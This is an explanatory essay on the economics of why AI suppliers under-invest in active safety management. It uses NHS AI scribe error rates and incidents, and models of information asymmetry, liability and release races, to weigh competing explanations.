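# Why commercial AI suppliers under-invest in active safety management

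## Active safety management and what under-investing in it means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products have to divide limited money, engineers and time between building features, winning sales and finding out how the product might hurt someone. The question is whether the safety work gets less than it should, and if so, why. People have long asked the same question about other products that can be hazardous, such as cars and medicines. "Supplier" here means any company that sells or offers an AI product, from a laboratory that trains large models to a small firm with a handful of hospital contracts. Many products have two suppliers, a model provider that trains a general model and a downstream firm that builds a product or service on it.

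Active safety management is the continuing work of looking for hazards, testing, monitoring use, investigating incidents and correcting the product. A supplier that only answers complaints is not actively managing safety, however promptly it answers. Regulators of medicines and medical devices call the part of this work done after the sale "post-market surveillance".

A tool that summarises hospital consultations illustrates what active safety management involves. The tool, which hospitals call an AI scribe or ambient voice technology, records the doctor and patient talking, turns the speech into text, and drafts a note or letter for the doctor to check before it enters the patient's record. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, typically does the drafting. The hospital buys the tool and the doctor uses it, but the patient has no part in the purchase.

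### From hazard analysis to correction

Active safety management starts with hazard analysis. Before release, the supplier's staff list the ways a summary could go wrong, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide what to do about it. National Health Service (NHS) England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes one such hazard, in which the tool records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. If a patient mentions that her sister thinks it might be epilepsy, for example, the note might record epilepsy. The supplier could redesign the tool to make the error rarer, add a check that flags every new diagnosis, or print a warning. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), ranks design changes first among such remedies and warnings last.

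In England, the standard DCB0129 requires the supplier to verify the product's safety and present the result in a safety case. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, describes a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a digital system is safe for use in healthcare. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to write its own. Both the supplier and the hospital therefore pay for this work, mostly through the salaries of clinicians and engineers. Patients get most of the benefit, though the supplier also gains a document that NHS buyers ask to see.

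Testing before release is harder than it is for ordinary software. A language model can produce different summaries of the same conversation, so a tester cannot rerun an old recording and expect the same output. Participants made this point at a February 2026 workshop on a real NHS summarising tool, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. Testers instead have to count omissions, misplaced emphasis and hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in what anyone said. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe, proposed a scheme for classifying such errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences for that study, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found hallucinations at a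 rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations, or roughly one in every 155 sentences checked, serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. This testing is expensive because experts must be paid to read the summaries, since automated scores often miss what is clinically relevant or dangerous, as *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* notes.

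Sometimes the customer checks the product for errors. The University of California, Davis health system piloted an AI scribe in 2024 before deploying one widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them. The physicians found something missing from 18% of the graded notes and something invented in 11.5%. In 19 notes, or 5.3%, they saw an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They were volunteers grading notes from their own consultations, so the rates may not carry over to other hospitals. Entering a grade took a median of 38 seconds, but most of the physicians, who were not paid to take part, graded fewer than the 20 notes the project team had requested, despite repeated reminders.

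Some failures appear only in use. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of medical error that conventional software tests missed because it emerged only under the urgency and complexity of real care. The product can also change after the sale. A downstream firm may move to a new version of the underlying model, which the workshop participants thought riskier than small changes to the model's instructions. Doctors may also read the drafts less closely as they come to trust them. Of the notes at Davis with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged, which could mean that those notes were fine or that nobody read them properly.

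Monitoring would let a supplier or hospital tell the difference. It means sampling notes, counting errors by accent and patient group, and checking whether review times are shrinking. The supplier pays to log what the tool does, and the hospital pays for audits. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. That is not always practical. The Davis team relied on the vendor for its editing figures and, for technical reasons, got note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Monitoring mostly benefits future patients, many of them at other hospitals that use the same tool.

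Active safety management also includes investigating incidents. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely recorded that he had diabetes. The summary, produced by Anima Health's tool Annie, also listed suspected heart disease and a fake hospital address. An investigator would want to know where the false entry arose, why human review did not stop it and how many other records contain the same fault. Searching the other records is likely to cost the most, and it helps people who may never learn that they were at risk. It also depends on someone noticing the first case. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, warned that errors may persist in a record if the patient does not catch them, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and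 diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, opened an inquiry into AI scribes in 2026. One reason, according to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, is that routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to pick up emerging risks.

Correction can mean rewriting the model's instructions, retraining it or going back to an earlier version. The workshop participants also considered going back to working without AI, but doubted that hospitals could always do so once their staffing and routines had adapted to the tool. Somebody must also fix the records that already contain the error. Correction takes engineering hours that the supplier might have spent on features, and it disrupts the hospital's work.

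The law partly settles how safety work is divided between suppliers and hospitals. Makers of medical devices in the UK have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale and to report serious incidents. MHRA's guidance of July 2026 confirmed that a tool which only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, so those duties do not apply to it, although the NHS applies DCB0129 to every digital health product it uses. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospitals the same day, sets out what they should have in place, including staff training, incident reporting, monitoring and contract rights to check performance when the supplier updates the model. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that responsibility for inaccurate notes will now fall more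 heavily on clinicians and on trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals. Under NHS England's earlier guidance, liability may also default to the trust if a supplier lacks sufficient cover or does not fully accept responsibility. Trusts may struggle with the work. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that many lacked the resources, skills or support to robustly assess and manage the risks of electronic prescribing software, an older kind of product.

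### Safety, efficacy and evidence

Buyers of AI products need to distinguish between efficacy, safety and evidence, which discussions of these products often conflate. Efficacy is how well the product does the job its supplier sells it to do; for the scribe, that job is to produce a complete and accurate note in less of the doctor's time. Safety concerns how often, and how badly, use of the product hurts someone. Evidence is whatever allows people outside the company to know how effective or safe the product is.

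Efficacy and safety overlap when the work a tool does protects people. One Davis physician found that the draft had left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and rated the omission 4 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. The hospital did not get the complete note it wanted, and a later doctor might need the missing details to recognise a serious illness. A tool that misses diagnoses is both ineffective and unsafe, and the same fix would address both faults.

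Still, safety and usefulness don't always go together. Another draft included the irrelevant detail that a patient was able to use a computer, which makes the note worse but endangers hardly anyone. A scribe that left blank every passage it could not transcribe with near certainty might be very safe but barely worth buying. Careful review by doctors catches errors but uses up some of the time that the tool was meant to save.

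Evidence is a separate matter, because a scribe may be excellent without any hospital being able to tell. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies of medical summarising. Every study tested its model internally, two also tested it on data from other institutions or populations, and one analysed the risks to patients. A hospital can learn something about performance from the other 29, but very little about harm. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary, and the clinic in that study fell back on doctors auditing their own notes. The cost of proof is the money, time and lost sales needed to produce evidence an outsider can trust.

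### When spending is too low

Under-investment means spending less on safety than would be worthwhile if the supplier counted everyone's gains and losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring the scribe costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $2 million, from $3 million to $1 million, so the monitoring is worthwhile for society. But if the supplier would bear only $10 million of the harm, with patients, hospitals and public funds bearing the rest, its own expected loss falls by only $0.2 million, from $0.3 million to $0.1 million. The supplier therefore declines to spend $1 million on monitoring.

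In general, a measure that costs c and lowers the chance of a harm H by d is worthwhile for society when d × H is greater than c. The supplier compares c with d × s × H + r, where s is the share of the harm it bears and r is any extra profit from customers who value the measure. With the numbers above, the supplier would pay for monitoring if it bore at least half of the harm, or if customers who wanted monitoring brought in another $0.8 million a year.

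Under this definition, a supplier can leave some risk in place without under-investing. If a second $1 million would only cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would save $0.5 million in expected harm, so spending the money elsewhere would be better for society as well as the supplier. The definition also doesn't specify who should do the safety work. Extra monitoring by the supplier reduces risk less where hospitals' own audits already catch most errors. In practice, a supplier has to estimate probabilities like the 3% and the 1% through testing and monitoring, which is the same work whose value it is trying to determine.

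Economists have terms for the reasons s and r might be small. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller, as a false diagnosis falls on the patient. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The scribe is close to a credence good, because a hospital sees at once that notes appear faster but would have to replay consultations to learn what they leave out. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the complaint that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The marginal customer is the one who is only just willing to buy. Suppliers give this customer's wishes the most weight in product decisions, because they have little reason to change the scribe for a hospital that would buy it anyway.

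Four views of suppliers' behaviour differ over which part of the comparison matters most. The first is that safety does not win customers, so r is close to zero. The second is that suppliers compete on speed and leave others to bear the harm, so s is small, and time spent on testing may also let a rival release first. The third is that proof costs too much and may show that the product works badly, so c is high and r could even be negative. The fourth view, which opposes the other three, is that the market already rewards safety through reputation, contracts and liability, and that outsiders mistake a sensible level of spending for neglect.

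The explanations for under-investment differ on whether buyers can recognise a safer product and pay more for it, and on how much of the loss falls on the seller when a tool does harm. They also differ on what trustworthy evidence of safety would cost and whether suppliers would like the results. The answers may differ between companies and markets. Weak demand, losses that fall on others and the cost of proving safety could all affect a single company, and the market might discipline firms that sell to hospitals but not those that sell chatbots to the public, or the reverse.

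## The view that safety does not win customers

A hospital that cannot tell which of two AI scribes is safer has no reason to pay more for the safer one, so the extra profit r from a safety measure is close to zero. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, make this argument about AI products in general in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They accept the standard economic view that companies spend the right amount on safety in a well-functioning market where everyone knows the risks, but they doubt that customers will know the risks of AI. Passengers cannot inspect the software that flies an aircraft, and even specialists struggle to explain the decisions of a complex machine learning model.

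### Safe and unsafe products at the same price

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that the quality of goods on sale can fall when sellers know that quality and buyers do not. His example was used cars. An owner learns over time whether her car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

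The same thing could happen to scribes. Suppose a careful scribe is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $75,000 to supply, while a careless one costs $50,000 but is worth only $60,000 because of its errors. These prices are invented. If half the scribes on sale are careful and hospitals cannot tell which, a hospital will pay up to $80,000 for any scribe. At that price the careful supplier makes $5,000 and the careless one $30,000, so some careful suppliers cut their safety work. Once only a quarter of the scribes are careful, a hospital will pay no more than $70,000, which is less than a careful scribe costs to supply. Suppliers stop selling careful scribes, and the price drops to $60,000. Each sale then creates $10,000 of value above cost, compared with the $25,000 a careful scribe would have created.

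In Akerlof's model, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. He assumed that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

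This has not happened to AI products. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to language models, rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day between January and April 2025. Customers can see for themselves that a model is fast or writes good code, and they pay for that. Akerlof's argument applies to the qualities they can't see, so it predicts a growing market in which suppliers compete on features and let safety decline.

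AI suppliers also differ from used-car sellers in that they choose how much safety to build in, while a used car's quality is already fixed when it comes up for sale. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. In a market of 20 equal-sized scribe suppliers, one that switched from careless to careful would raise the value of the average scribe by $2,000. All 20 could then charge $2,000 more, but only the one that switched would pay the extra $25,000 per hospital.

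Akerlof also assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell. An AI supplier that has done little testing may know hardly more about its error rate than its customers do. In his model, trade goes ahead normally if both sides are equally ignorant. But suppliers still lack the incentive to invest, because buyers pay nothing extra for safety they cannot observe.

### The customer who is only just willing to buy

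Better information might not solve the problem. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, considered a monopolist that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. He argued that the seller can learn from prices only what the marginal customer will pay for, not how much quality matters to customers who would have bought anyway.

Suppose a supplier sells its scribe at a single yearly price to three clinics, which record 4,000, 5,000 and 11,000 consultations a year. Each note saves $10 of a doctor's time and causes errors that cost the clinic $2 on average, for a net benefit of $8. The supplier does best by charging $32,000, the most that the smallest clinic will pay, and selling to all three. It could now spend $15,000 a year on a safety measure that halves the cost of errors, which would save the three clinics $20,000 between them. But the smallest clinic would save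 only $4,000, so the supplier can raise its price by only $4,000 without losing that clinic. The supplier declines because it would spend $15,000 to collect an extra $12,000.

*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) models when this happens with dangerous products. A customer of type x gets a benefit of b₀ + bx from the product and suffers a harm h with probability πx, and the firm can pay to lower π. The customer's net benefit is b₀ + (b − πh)x. If b is greater than πh, as it is for the clinics (where x is the number of notes, b is $10 and πh is $2), heavy users gain most from the product and the marginal customer is a light user with little to lose from accidents, so the firm spends too little on safety. If b is less than πh, the marginal customer suffers the most accidents, and the firm spends more on safety than its average customer would want.

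So Spence's argument does not always imply that suppliers will neglect safety. A hospital that hesitates to buy an AI scribe because it is worried about errors is a marginal customer too, and a supplier that wants its business has a reason to reduce errors. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether hesitant customers are worried about errors or indifferent to them.

Spence's problem is likely to be worse for products sold at a flat subscription than for those sold by use. Hua and Spier assume that the firm cannot charge heavy users more, but model providers commonly charge by the token. If the scribe's supplier charged by the note, it could raise its price from $8 to $9 after the improvement and collect an extra $20,000 on the clinics' 20,000 notes, which more than covers the $15,000.

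### Rewards inside the company

Even a supplier whose owners want safer products has to get its staff to produce them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. They cite critics who argue that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, paying more for one task draws attention away from the others, so a bonus for any task becomes less desirable as the other tasks get harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

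Safety is much harder to measure than sign-ups, because the result of good safety work is usually that nothing happens. In the monitoring example of the previous section, $1 million a year cut the yearly chance of a serious harm from 3% to 1%. A manager who skips the monitoring still has a 97% chance of a year without a serious harm, compared with 99% for one who pays for it, so an annual review would hardly ever show a difference between them. But the manager who skipped it would have another $1 million to spend on winning customers. If her bonus depends on sign-ups, funding the monitoring would be against her own interest.

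AI suppliers could use Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies. Their model favours giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A supplier could pay its sales staff by results and put its safety engineers on fixed salaries in a separate team. It could also use rules in place of rewards, such as forbidding any release without a completed hazard analysis. These arrangements protect safety staff's time, but someone senior still has to decide how many of them to employ. If investors judge that person by growth, he or she has the same incentive to favour growth over safety. How far the theory applies to a particular supplier depends on how that supplier pays its people.

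### What a new customer is worth

Suppliers chase sign-ups partly because a customer may be expensive to lose and slow to leave. The computer scientist Ross Anderson set out the reasons in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a paper on why companies sold insecure software. Software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so most of what an additional customer pays is profit. Many products also become more useful as more people use them. Customers also face switching costs, the money and effort needed to move to a rival. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the present value of a company's customer base should equal those customers' total switching costs.

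Suppose a hospital would have to spend $60,000 to retrain doctors and connect a different scribe to its patient records. Over the life of the contract, its current supplier can charge up to $60,000 more than an equally good rival before the hospital would save money by switching. Winning that hospital is therefore worth about $60,000, and may be worth more to a young company whose next round of funding depends on how fast it is growing.

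Now suppose the supplier could spend $1 million on a feature that wins 30 such hospitals and returns $1.8 million. Spending the same money on monitoring would save the supplier $0.2 million if it bore a tenth of the harm and $1 million if it bore half, which is less than the feature returns in either case. Monitoring would return more only if the supplier bore more than 90% of the harm or if monitoring also attracted customers. If the supplier bore a tenth of the harm, monitoring would have to attract 27 hospitals, almost as many as the feature does.

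But a company that can afford two worthwhile investments doesn't have to choose between them. A supplier that bears less than half of the harm would reject the monitoring even if it had no feature to build, and one that bears more than 90% would fund monitoring first. The feature can displace monitoring only when the supplier's share is between those figures. At 70%, for example, monitoring returns $1.4 million on $1 million, so the supplier should want to fund both.

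Whether a supplier can invest in both safety and new features depends on which resources are scarce. An established company can usually raise money for a project that pays for itself, but engineers who know the product well and spare weeks before a release are harder to find. Askell and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in responsible development once the same resources would earn more elsewhere, provided that the resources are interchangeable. In a firm with five engineers they often are, because an engineer tracing the cause of a hallucination can't also be connecting the product to the next hospital's records. A large supplier can hire clinicians to grade the product's notes without taking anyone off feature work, so it has a weaker excuse for not doing so.

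The $1.8 million is also the supplier's gain, which may differ from society's. Most of it comes at a rival's expense if the 30 hospitals leave a rival that served them equally well, but the feature may have done real good if they had no scribe before. Fradkin looked at three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found no obvious loss of usage by competing companies in any of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its own predecessor, while Google's two Gemini models seemed to attract new usage. Three releases are a small sample, but they are a reason not to assume that money spent on features is wasted.

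Fradkin's data also raise doubts about lock-in. Developers took up new models within weeks, and popular applications used several models at once. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one interface, so its customers probably switch more readily than most, and the data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Even so, some customers appeared loyal. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens against $1.25 and scored lower on a coding benchmark. Google's initial limits on developers' use of Gemini may partly explain this. A downstream firm's product that is built into a hospital's records and routines is probably harder to replace than the model underneath it. Where switching is easy, each customer is worth less, but the supplier must keep adding features to retain its customers.

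### Software and self-driving cars

Software companies faced these incentives long before AI suppliers did. Anderson describes the "Microsoft philosophy" of shipping a product on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3. He argues that this was perfectly rational in a market where the first product to attract a large following tends to keep it, though critics attributed it to Bill Gates's character. Microsoft also had to win over the developers who wrote programs for Windows. Compulsory security would have made their work harder, so Windows 95 and 98 had little of it. Windows NT had access controls, but developers could easily bypass them.

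A model provider is in a similar position with the firms that build on its model. A safeguard that blocks some legitimate requests, or a rule that firms must log how their customers use the product, makes the model less attractive to build on. The patients or other users whom the safeguard protects usually have no say in which model the firm picks.

In his paper, Anderson argues from examples and does not measure how much security the market failed to supply. The paper was still influential. In *Security Economics*, a later look back at the field, he notes that people often date the subject from the earlier paper, and that the European Union adopted some of the field's studies as policy. Shipping early is also less reckless than it sounds if the supplier then monitors the product and repairs it. But switching costs weaken the incentive to repair it, because by version 3 many customers can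 no longer easily leave.

Self-driving car companies face pressure from investors as well as customers. In *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, writes that venture capital can commit a company to producing something within about five years, which he considers far too short for deploying these cars at scale. To raise more money, the company needs milestones that investors can see. One is removing the human safety driver, which looks like progress whether or not the car is ready.

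The way investors make their money adds to the problem. They profit when the company lists on a stock market or a competitor buys it, and Koopman says that such deals have historically rewarded apparent progress on functionality. Spending on safety before a sale is hard to justify if it will be someone else's problem afterwards. In the invented example used earlier, a company that does no monitoring has a 3% chance of a serious harm each year. It therefore has an 86% chance of getting through five years without one, so its founders and investors would probably have sold before anything went wrong.

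Koopman grants that a company planning to run its cars for decades has good reason to make them reasonably safe. His claim is about companies with shorter horizons, and he bases it on observation of the industry rather than data on what firms spent. Self-driving car accidents are hard to hide, whereas an error in a medical note can go unnoticed for years, so an AI supplier planning an exit would have even less to fear from neglecting safety.

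### Warranties, brands and certificates

A safer supplier would like to prove that it is safer. Akerlof listed ways sellers do this, including guarantees, brand names and licences. These signals work when they cost a careless supplier more than a careful one.

A supplier might persuade hospitals to pay the full $100,000 for a scribe by guaranteeing to pay them $50,000 for every serious error. If the careful scribe makes one such error a year per ten hospitals, the guarantee costs its supplier $5,000 per hospital and leaves a profit of $20,000. If the careless scribe makes one a year at every hospital, the guarantee costs its supplier $50,000 per hospital and leaves no profit. That supplier would do better to sell without a guarantee for $60,000 and make $10,000. Only the careful supplier would then offer the guarantee, so hospitals could trust it. But if hospitals notice only one serious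 error in ten, the careless supplier pays out just $5,000 and makes $45,000 per hospital, more than the careful one. Every supplier would then offer the guarantee, and hospitals could not use it to identify the careful one. A guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that buyers find hardest to detect, which are the errors that created the problem.

Suppliers may also have reasons to withhold a guarantee that would work. In Hua and Spier's model, heavy users would pay the most for the product but also collect the most compensation. The compensation acts as a discount for them, so a firm that cannot charge them more disclaims liability to avoid giving it. Competition doesn't necessarily help. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) found that competing firms have an incentive to cut both the promised compensation and the price. This attracts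 customers who rarely have accidents and leaves the firms with less reason to make the product safe.

A brand encourages quality because its owner could lose sales by selling a bad product. Akerlof gives the example of chain restaurants beside American highways, which serve travellers who don't know the local places. A traveller who eats a bad hamburger can avoid the whole chain afterwards. A hospital can punish the maker of an AI scribe in the same way only if it discovers the errors and can afford to switch. A large company with many products has more sales at risk, so its name should be some evidence of quality. But Anderson notes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because they are unlikely to lose their jobs over the choice if things go wrong.

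How far a certificate can be trusted depends on who chooses and pays the examiner. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating computer security, the government tested products that it intended to rely on. A later European scheme made the vendor pay, and the international Common Criteria copied it. Vendors then had a reason to shop around for the examiner who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in every one. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than typical ones, but he also saw no real penalty for examiners who did poor work. The safety case for a scribe is open to a similar objection, since the supplier writes it.

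Faking safety can even be a good investment, according to Koopman, who uses the term "safety theater" for spending that gives a company an aura of safety. Unless a company commits to the industry's safety standards, he adds, telling theater from real safety work may take a close examination of its practices and culture, which few customers can carry out.

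## The view that competition on speed leaves others to bear the harm

Even if hospitals could identify safer AI scribes and would pay more for them, a supplier might still release its scribe too early, because testing takes time as well as money. If the supplier spends six more months on tests and 30 hospitals sign with a rival in the meantime, it might have to cover the $60,000 that each would spend on switching, or $1.8 million in all, to win them back. If it skips the tests, the errors they would have caught harm patients, who have no say in the hospitals' contracts.

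Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that developing AI responsibly includes being willing to delay a release, so a company gives up the most by acting responsibly when being first is most valuable. The first company can lock in customers and secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. Economists call a lasting gain of this kind a first-mover advantage.

Customers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for their own. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the vehicles.

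Askell and colleagues believe many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts on this preference alone. Each company then does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, and all of them end up with more risk than they wanted. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they find implausible but useful as a worst case.

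A panel nominated by thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD warned in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 that the drive to outpace competitors can lead companies to give less time and fewer resources to managing risks (summarised in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*). Governments may also do too little if they fear that safety policy would hold back their own industry. The panel was also worried that many organisations now rely on a few models, so a single flaw could disrupt several industries at once. Most of the people affected would have no contract with the model provider.

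### How much of the harm a supplier should bear

Choi and colleagues begin with a single supplier, which separates the effect of harm to others from the effect of competition. The supplier's product is unsafe with probability λ. In each period, a safe product earns the supplier a profit of B and gives consumers a surplus of C, the product's value to them beyond what they pay. An unsafe product causes harm D, of which the supplier pays L through liability. The supplier can release the product now or test it for a period first. If a released product proves unsafe, the supplier withdraws it and it does no further harm.

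When the test is perfect, releasing one period early earns the supplier (1 − λ)B on average and costs it λL. Society gains (1 − λ)(B + C) and loses λD. The supplier and society therefore want the same release date, whatever the risk, if D/L = (B + C)/B. This is equivalent to (D − L)/L = C/B, which means that the harm the supplier does not pay for, divided by its liability, must equal consumer surplus divided by profit. Choi and colleagues prove that the same condition holds when the test is imperfect.

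If consumers gain three times as much as the supplier, for example, the supplier should bear a quarter of the harm. Suppose that profit is $10 million a period, consumer surplus is $30 million and an unsafe product would do $440 million of harm. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.) With liability of $110 million, the supplier will release early if the risk is below 8.3%, and early release is worthwhile for society below the same threshold. At a risk of 5%, early release is worth $4 million to the supplier and $16 million to society as a whole.

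Making the supplier pay for all of the harm would make it too cautious, because it collects only a quarter of the benefit. At the same 5% risk, it would expect to earn $9.5 million from early release and pay out $22 million for harm, so it would hold the product back, and consumers would go without an expected benefit of $28.5 million. It would release early only if the risk was below 2.2%.

But bearing a quarter of the harm gives a supplier the right incentive only for deciding when to release. Choi and colleagues leave spending on safety out of their model, and once it is included, no single level of liability gets both decisions right. Over a single period, reducing the risk from 5% to 4% would be worth $4.8 million to society but only $1.2 million to a supplier that bears a quarter of the harm. If the reduction cost $3 million, that supplier would release at the right time but under-invest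 in safety. A supplier that bore all of the harm would gain $4.5 million from each percentage point it removed, which is close to the right incentive, but full liability would keep some worthwhile products off the market.

### When two suppliers race

Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical supplier. Each can release in the first period, or test its product and release in the second. A supplier that releases alone in the first period has the whole market for that period. If its product is safe and its rival enters in the second period, it keeps more than half of the market, and a larger share means a larger first-mover advantage. Suppliers that release at the same time split the market and the liability equally.

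Now suppose the risk is 10% and testing is perfect, with the same profit, harm and liability as before. Both scribes use the same underlying model, so either both are safe or neither is. The table shows one supplier's expected profit over the two periods, in millions of dollars, depending on how much of the market the first supplier to release would keep.

| | Keeps 80% | Keeps 70% | Keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
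| Both wait | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both release early | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| It releases early, rival waits | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Early release loses money, because serving the market in the first period brings in $9 million on average and costs $11 million in liability. Two suppliers that could make a binding agreement would therefore both wait. But if the first to release keeps 80% of the market, each supplier does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early, and each makes $1 million less than if both had waited. Society loses $8 million, even though the same level of liability would lead a single supplier to choose the right date.

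At 70%, a supplier prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both waiting and both releasing can therefore persist, and which one occurs depends on what each supplier expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release, a race driven by fear of missing out. It can happen partly because a supplier bears all of the first-period loss if it releases alone but only half if its rival releases too. At 60%, both suppliers wait.

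Races are also more likely when the two products share flaws. If one product is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, so an early supplier can expect to face a rival later and values its head start more. The effect is small in this example. Early release becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, when the first supplier keeps at least 72% of the market, compared with 75% if the flaws were independent.

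### When each waits for the other

Shared flaws can also cause the opposite problem, in which suppliers wait too long to release. If tests are unreliable and both products use the same model, a supplier can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases. Suppose the risk is 12%, testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first to release keeps only 60% of the market. If one supplier goes first, the two make $4.4 million between them, compared with $3.0 million if both wait. But the first supplier gets only $0.9 million, while its rival gets $3.5 million. Neither will go first, even though an early release would also be better for society with liability set at a quarter of the harm.

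Choi and colleagues work out when suppliers race to release and when both wait too long, assuming liability equals one period's profit. With liability that low, a supplier would release early even without competition at any risk below 50%, so competition only makes a difference to very risky products. Leaving aside races that depend on fear of missing out, a race can happen at a risk of 55% if the first supplier keeps more than 61% of the market, and at a risk of 60% if it keeps more than 75%. Above a risk of two-thirds, no market share is large enough to cause a race. Between two-thirds and 73%, the danger is that both suppliers wait when one should release, and above 73% waiting is the right decision. Better testing can make either problem more or less likely.

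These results assume that an unsafe product does its harm in the first period and that everybody sees it. But errors in a scribe's notes can go unnoticed for years. A rival that waited would then learn little from another supplier's release, and that supplier might never pay for the harm. Suppliers in such a market have less reason to wait than the model implies.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

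The suppliers in that model choose only when to release. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also lets companies choose how much to spend on safety. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

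Dividing the industry among more companies raises that risk, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. As a simplified example, suppose the industry spends $100 million on speed and a company's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. If two equal companies compete and one moves another $10 million from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. With ten equal companies, the same move raises it from 10% to 18%. A company without rivals would gain nothing, because it would win anyway.

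The model also has a critical market size. Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger, they expect to lose and still race. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose that ten companies are equally likely to win, that a catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion, that the winner of a race without one would gain $60 billion, and that the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Each company expects to lose $36.4 billion by racing. But if one company's departure would lower the risk only to 39%, that company would expect to lose $39 billion by leaving.

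This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they may also have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety. In the model, giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra resources can also make AGI safer below the critical size, presumably because a company that expects to gain has something to protect, but they increase the danger above that size.

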